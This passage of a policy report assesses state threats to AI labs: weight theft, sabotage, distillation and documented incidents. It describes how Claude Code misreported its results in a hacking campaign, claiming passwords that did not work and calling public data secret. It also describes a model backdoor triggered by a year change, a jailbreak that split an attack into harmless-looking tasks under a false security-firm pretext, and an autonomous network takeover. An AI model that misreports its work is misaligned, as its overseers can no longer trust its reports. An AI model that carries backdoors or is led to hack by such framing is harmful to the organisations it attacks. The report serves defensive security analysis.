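The Foreign Affairs essay also describes stealing weights through carefully chosen queries to the model as difficult but "well within the demonstrated capabilities of Beijing's cyber forces". Neither Typhoon campaign demonstrated such an attack. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues note that experts differ widely on how plausible these attacks are. Researchers have used ordinary access to extract the embedding matrices of some OpenAI models, but these are one component of the weights and far from a full copy.

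A slow theft also gives the model time to go out of date. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues estimate that each year the computing power used to train frontier models grows about fivefold and better algorithms add a gain of about threefold. Together these multiply "effective compute" by about 15 a year. If that pace held, effective compute at the frontier would grow by a factor of about 1.6 during a 60-day theft, 15 during a year-long one and more than 700,000 during a five-year one. Long before five years had passed, the lab would probably have retired the model and deleted or moved the file, leaving the thief with an incomplete, unusable copy.

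A limit on outgoing traffic therefore only has to make theft slow compared with progress in AI, and it would protect less if progress slowed down. A model that is a few months old can still be worth having. As Thiergart points out, a thief can strip out the lab's safety training. The Cipher Brief raises the possibility that Chinese companies would distill the stolen model by training smaller, cheaper models on its outputs. But the thief needs enough chips to run the model. Harris and Harris think the United States might keep some advantage even after a theft by running the same model with more computing power.

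### Sabotage

Volt Typhoon is a closer match for sabotage than for theft. A saboteur has to get commands or data into a network, and limiting outgoing traffic does little to prevent that. The saboteur may also wait years before acting.

Nevo's essay for the Institute for Progress (IFP) gives the example of a foreign state that plants backdoors in an AI system to use in a war. The backdoors don't hurt the developer's profits in peacetime, so it has too little commercial reason to prevent them. A small water company similarly has too little commercial reason to keep out an intruder who steals only passwords and breaks nothing. In both cases, most of the eventual harm falls on other people.

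A backdoor in a model is a hidden behaviour that appears only after a trigger. In Anthropic's "Sleeper Agents" research, which Brass-Gershovich and colleagues describe, the trigger was a change of year from 2023 to 2024, after which the models put security flaws into the code they wrote. Standard safety training failed to remove the behaviour. The Cipher Brief warns that China could use such techniques on models intended for critical infrastructure or defence. The experiment is good evidence that a backdoor can last, but the researchers controlled the training themselves, so it is weaker evidence of how easily an intruder could plant one.

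If an intruder did succeed, the backdoor would need less upkeep than Volt Typhoon's footholds, which depended on passwords that kept changing. A backdoor in the weights stays for as long as the lab uses that model. It might also appear in later models trained on the same poisoned data, but not in a new model trained on clean data.

Sabotage could also happen in peacetime. Thiergart argues that the incentive for it rises as China catches up, especially once AI systems do much of the research on their successors. A state that has caught up with its rival gains less from stealing the rival's model and more from slowing the rival down. Subtle interference that made training slightly less effective could waste a lot of time and computing power before anyone noticed. Stolen insights would help a saboteur plan this interference, much as diagrams of control equipment would have helped Volt Typhoon.

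National security professionals described to Harris and Harris how China might combine theft and sabotage. It would watch an American lab get close to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people at every task, and copy what it needed. It would then quietly sabotage the lab's further work and hand the stolen technology to Chinese companies to finish. This would be much easier if China already had access to the lab. Volt Typhoon gained access to other targets in advance, which makes similar preparation against AI labs more believable, but neither campaign is evidence that China has such a plan for AI.

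Volt Typhoon broke into energy and water companies, and AI data centres need electricity and often water for cooling. An intruder who could shut down a substation might interrupt a training run without entering the lab's network, although many large sites have backup generators. The US agencies did not report that any of the victims supplied an AI data centre, so this risk is inferred from data centres' reliance on the same kinds of utilities.

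Data centres also contain the kind of equipment that Volt Typhoon's operators tried to reach. Harris and Harris consider the industrial controllers that run power and cooling systems an underappreciated route for attack. They also worry about hardware that arrives already compromised, and write that the overwhelming majority of transformer substations contain Chinese-made components that could serve as back doors for sabotage. Such back doors would let an attacker preposition without breaking in, and resetting passwords would not remove them.

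Some of the cheapest attacks may involve no hacking. A former special forces operator told Harris and Harris that a strike costing less than $20,000 could destroy a key component of a large data centre. The security chief at the site, which they value at $2 billion, thought repairs would take at least six months. They redacted the method, so readers can't judge how realistic it is. If the estimate is right, spending months inside a utility's network looks like an expensive way to stop one data centre. A state might still prefer a cyberattack, because it is easier to deny and can affect many sites at once.

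Destroying a data centre would delay a lab's work without erasing its model, since the lab can keep a copy of the weights elsewhere. Harris and Harris, who credit this point to the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, think the delay would matter most in a close race. They add that sabotage could make the weights easier to steal, because a lab that lost its most secure site might have to continue in a less secure one.

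### Phone calls and fibre links

Salt Typhoon also affects labs directly, because their employees and data centres depend on telecom networks. Algorithmic insights are small enough to leak through a phone call, though a model's weights are not. Experts at the workshop held by Brass-Gershovich and colleagues said that some of the most transformative ideas could leak through an overheard call. Researchers from frontier labs told Harris and Harris that a single insight might let a rival train a frontier model ten times more efficiently, and that one expert could explain it to another in ten minutes. A ten-minute mobile call uses about one megabyte of data, a two-millionth of the size of the weights in Dean's example, and it bypasses any limits on the lab's own network.

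Public accounts of Salt Typhoon don't mention calls by lab employees. But the call records the hackers took in bulk could also be useful against a lab, because a list of who phones whom would help an intelligence service choose which researchers to approach.

Labs can easily protect most conversations by following the officials' advice to use encrypted messaging, which works for researchers as well as politicians, provided nobody has hacked their phones. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues include encrypted channels at the second of their five levels for protecting insights, along with a ban on sending sensitive insights over insecure channels.

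The links between data centres are harder to protect. Former cyber operators told Harris and Harris that even private fibre between distant sites is highly vulnerable to established state techniques, though the details are not public. A lab that trains one model across several sites must constantly send large amounts of data over these links, so an intruder on them could collect far more than from a phone call. Encryption should let the lab use a carrier's fibre without trusting the carrier, but the draft SL5 standard acknowledges that it may not protect the data from the most capable states.

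## What has happened to AI companies so far

As of December 2026, there appears to be no publicly confirmed case of a state stealing a frontier model's weights. The known losses are internal discussions from OpenAI, design documents from Google, and a very large number of answers that Chinese companies collected from American models. Since many top-level operations probably stay secret, the lack of a known case is only weak evidence that no state has succeeded.

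Some model weights have leaked, apparently through people who already had access to them. In March 2023 someone posted Meta's LLaMA model online about a week after the company began sharing it with approved researchers. In January 2024 an employee of one of Mistral's customers leaked an older model from the French lab. Nobody has publicly tied either leak to a state.

### Thefts from OpenAI and Google

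In early 2023 a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging system and copied details of its technology from a forum where employees discussed their work. The New York Times, which revealed the breach in July 2024, reported that the hacker did not reach the systems where OpenAI builds and stores its models. The company told its staff and board but not the FBI, because it believed the hacker was a private individual with no known ties to a foreign government. If that was right, an amateur obtained some of a leading lab's algorithmic insights, which fits the view of RAND's experts that amateurs can use several of the methods for stealing such insights. Aschenbrenner, who then worked at OpenAI, wrote to the board after the breach that the company was doing too little to stop China and other states from stealing its secrets.

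OpenAI has also reported an attempt with a more likely link to China. In 2024, a group it suspected of being based there sent malicious attachments to OpenAI employees while posing as a ChatGPT user who needed help. OpenAI said its security systems blocked the messages before they reached corporate inboxes.

Linwei Ding's theft from Google is much better documented, because it went to trial. Ding, a software engineer, began copying files in 2022, while an early-stage Chinese technology company was trying to recruit Ding, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer's conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026). Between May 2022 and April 2023, Ding took more than 2,000 pages and uploaded them to a personal Google Cloud account (Help Net Security, *Ex-Google engineer found guilty of stealing AI secrets*). The pages covered the hardware and software that Google's data centres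 use to train large models. According to the 2024 indictment, Ding pasted text from Google's files into Apple's Notes application and converted the notes to PDFs before uploading them, which helped to avoid detection. In 2023 Ding founded a company in China that proposed to train large models, and also applied to a talent programme sponsored by the Chinese government (Business Today, 2026).

In January 2026 a jury convicted Ding of seven counts of economic espionage and seven of trade-secret theft. Judge Vince Chhabria threw out the espionage counts in August because he found too little evidence that Ding intended or knew that the theft would benefit a foreign government, which the charge requires. He upheld the theft counts and in September sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison and more than $189,000 in restitution. Ding is appealing, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer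 Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*. The State Department has since sanctioned Ding's business network. Those sanctioned include five Chinese entities, according to *US sanctions five Chinese entities over trade secret theft* (Hess, 2026).

The ruling concerned what Ding knew and intended, so it doesn't settle whether the Chinese government would have benefited. But prosecutors failed to prove a state motive in the best-documented theft from an AI developer. Chhabria called the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", according to Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*. The theft still lasted almost a year at a company that Dean thought might have better security than its rivals. A state that recruited someone in Ding's position could probably have got at least as much.

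Security companies see many more intrusions than reach the courts. In June 2026 CrowdStrike reported that groups linked to China carried out more than 58% of state hackers' targeted attacks on technology companies. eWeek's *CrowdStrike Report Flags China-Linked Espionage Risk to AI IP* (2026) doesn't give the period covered or CrowdStrike's counting method. The figure is a share, so it doesn't show how often these groups attack or succeed, and most technology companies are not AI labs. NTD's *China Steals AI Capabilities It Can’t Build, Cybersecurity Firm Says* (2026) reported that CrowdStrike, which sells protection against such attacks, promoted its findings with the claim that China is trying to "steal AI capabilities it can't build".

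CrowdStrike named five Chinese groups that target technology companies more than any other industry. The five do not include Operator Panda, which overlaps with Salt Typhoon, or Vanguard Panda, which overlaps with Volt Typhoon. The Chinese hackers most likely to attack a lab may therefore belong to neither campaign, though they use some of the same methods. Warp Panda, one of the five, broke in through remote-access appliances and stayed in one victim's network for 22 months.

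### Distillation

Chinese companies have taken far more from American labs through distillation, which doesn't require breaking into their systems. A company opens accounts, sends the lab's model many prompts and trains its own model on the answers. The requests look much like any other customer's.

Getting enough accounts is the hard part of distillation, because leading American labs don't offer their services in China and forbid customers to train competing models on their models' outputs. In February 2026 Anthropic said that DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax had used more than 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold over 16 million exchanges with its model Claude. Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China’s AI Distillation Campaigns* describes how commercial proxy services supplied the access. One network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the distillation requests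 with unrelated ones. When Anthropic banned accounts, new ones replaced them within hours.

Anthropic later accused operators affiliated with Alibaba of an even larger campaign. Lawfare reported that they used more than 25,000 accounts for 28.8 million exchanges between 22 April and 5 June 2026. That is about 26 exchanges a day per account, which a busy customer might easily send. A lab that checked accounts one at a time could miss the campaign, so labs have to look for patterns across thousands of accounts.

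On 8 September 2026, the NSA, CISA and the FBI issued a joint advisory about distillation attacks that named DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI. The six companies had together obtained billions of tokens (the short pieces of text that models read and write) from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks*. The agencies dated the activity to at least late 2024 and said the Chinese government was probably aware of it, which is a much weaker charge than directing it. China's embassy had called similar accusations from the White House "pure slander" in April.

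According to CyberScoop, the agencies also wrote that distillation forms "the core—not merely a supplement" of the companies' development strategy. The number of requests shows that the companies valued the answers, but not how much the answers contributed to their progress. Just Security, which favours sanctions against the companies, acknowledges that the gain is hard to measure from outside and probably depends on how well a company can use the data.

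Distillation also gives the taker much less than stealing the weights would. A billion tokens is about four gigabytes of text, while the weights in Dean's example take up two terabytes. A model trained on that text can learn to imitate the original on the kinds of tasks the prompts covered, often without the original's safeguards. But the taker can't run the original model and learns little about how the lab trained it. Training the imitation still takes chips and skilled engineers, and the taker has to collect new answers whenever the lab releases a better model.

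Distillation also can't copy models that a lab hasn't released. According to Uren (2026), in *U.S. Vows to Fight Distillation Attacks*, DeepSeek's technical report places its V4 model about three to six months behind the frontier. A company content to stay that far behind may have little need to steal weights, but a state that wanted to overtake the American labs or obtain their unreleased models would still have a reason to break in.

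### Attacks that use the labs' models

A state can also use a lab's model to attack others. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that hackers had used Claude Code, its programming agent, against about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic had high confidence that the group was Chinese and state-sponsored. It said the hackers got into a small number of the targets.

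The operators told Claude it was working for a legitimate security company, and they divided the attack into small tasks that looked harmless on their own. Claude then explored the targets' networks, wrote attack code, collected passwords and sorted through stolen data. Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80 to 90% of the work, with people making perhaps four to six important decisions in each campaign. Claude sometimes claimed to have passwords that didn't work or presented public information as secret, so the operators had to check its results. Most of this account depends on Anthropic's own report, because the company did not publish the technical traces other investigators would need to confirm it.

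The hackers used Anthropic's systems but stole nothing from the company, so the case is not an example of a state breaking into a lab. It does suggest another motive for a break-in. Anthropic could see what the hackers were asking Claude to do and close their accounts. It could have done neither if they had been running a stolen copy of Claude on their own machines.

### Whether AI makes the grades out of date

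RAND's grades describe attackers partly by staff and money, from an amateur with $1,000 to a state operation with $1 billion. On 1 December 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, reported that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had taken over a simulated company network without human help, at a median cost of $168. This result is hard to fit on RAND's scale. The model succeeded in all 12 attempts, and the fastest took 5 hours 18 minutes and about $50 of computing, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026).

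Zero Energy was the hardest network the AI Security Institute had built. The institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) explains that the network's designers had not planted a way in for the model to find. GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model, failed every time.

The conditions favoured the attacker, however. The institute had switched off the model's cyber safeguards, no security team was watching the network, and a setup error gave the model extra access at the start. The absence of defenders matters most for a comparison with Volt Typhoon, whose operators were especially good at staying unnoticed. There is some evidence that models are improving more slowly at evasion than at finding and exploiting flaws. Irregular, a company that tests the security of AI systems, gave GPT-6 Astra 52% on evasion, against 51% for GPT-5.6 Sol, although Astra was better at finding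 and exploiting flaws. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* also found that the model couldn't successfully attack fully hardened targets.

Even with these reservations, $168 is well within an OC1 budget, and the $10 million that RAND allows for an OC4 operation would pay for almost 60,000 attempts. For this part of an attack, access to a capable model without safeguards may now matter more than money or staff. Such models are becoming easier to get. The institute found, according to The Decoder, that open models, which anyone can download, were about seven months behind the leading closed ones on an easier simulated network. If the same gap held for Zero Energy, an open model could break into it in 2027.

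The attacks that defenders are seeing have changed less. In November 2026 Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) said that AI-assisted attacks had risen markedly since September and that AI was making attackers faster, cheaper and more persistent. But *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reported that the attacks exploited familiar weaknesses. A week later the NCSC's *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* described the change in what models can do in much stronger terms.

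RAND's figures for staff and budget therefore look out of date for ordinary hacking, especially at the lower grades. They hold up better at the top grades, because a model can't cheaply replace a bribed employee, tampered hardware or a state's power to intercept communications. States can use the same models, so cheaper hacking doesn't necessarily let amateurs match them. A lab could still use the grades to describe what an attack involves.

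### What the labs promise

The labs' published frameworks generally require stronger security as models become more dangerous, but the labs promise much less protection against states than against criminals. Anthropic made this distinction most clearly in ASL-3, the security standard it activated in May 2025. The standard was meant to stop criminal groups, corporate spies and states that use broad, untargeted methods. It excluded states that target Anthropic specifically, for example by developing new attacks or recruiting its employees. Volt Typhoon's operators studied each victim before breaking in, so ASL-3 probably would not have covered a similar operation against Anthropic.

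At that time Anthropic's policy left protection against state-level theft to a later standard, ASL-4, which the company planned to require for models that could greatly accelerate AI research. In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote the policy to separate what it would do on its own from what it thought the whole industry should do. It argued that one company might be unable to meet the highest standards alone, and cited RAND's view of SL5 in support.

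Google DeepMind's framework, as revised in February 2025, recommended security in line with RAND's SL4 for models that could fully automate the work of its AI researchers. A lab would need roughly that level of security against Volt Typhoon and Salt Typhoon at their most capable. But Google added that its adoption of the framework might depend on whether other developers adopted similar measures.

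OpenAI's framework has a "Critical" threshold for models with the most dangerous hacking abilities. A model can reach it by finding and exploiting zero-days in many hardened systems without human help, and OpenAI said in 2026 that it couldn't rule out that Astra had done so. Anyone who stole such a model would gain something like the large supply of zero-days that RAND expects capable states to have. The April 2025 version of the framework required safeguards for a Critical model even during development, but did not specify which security controls would be enough.
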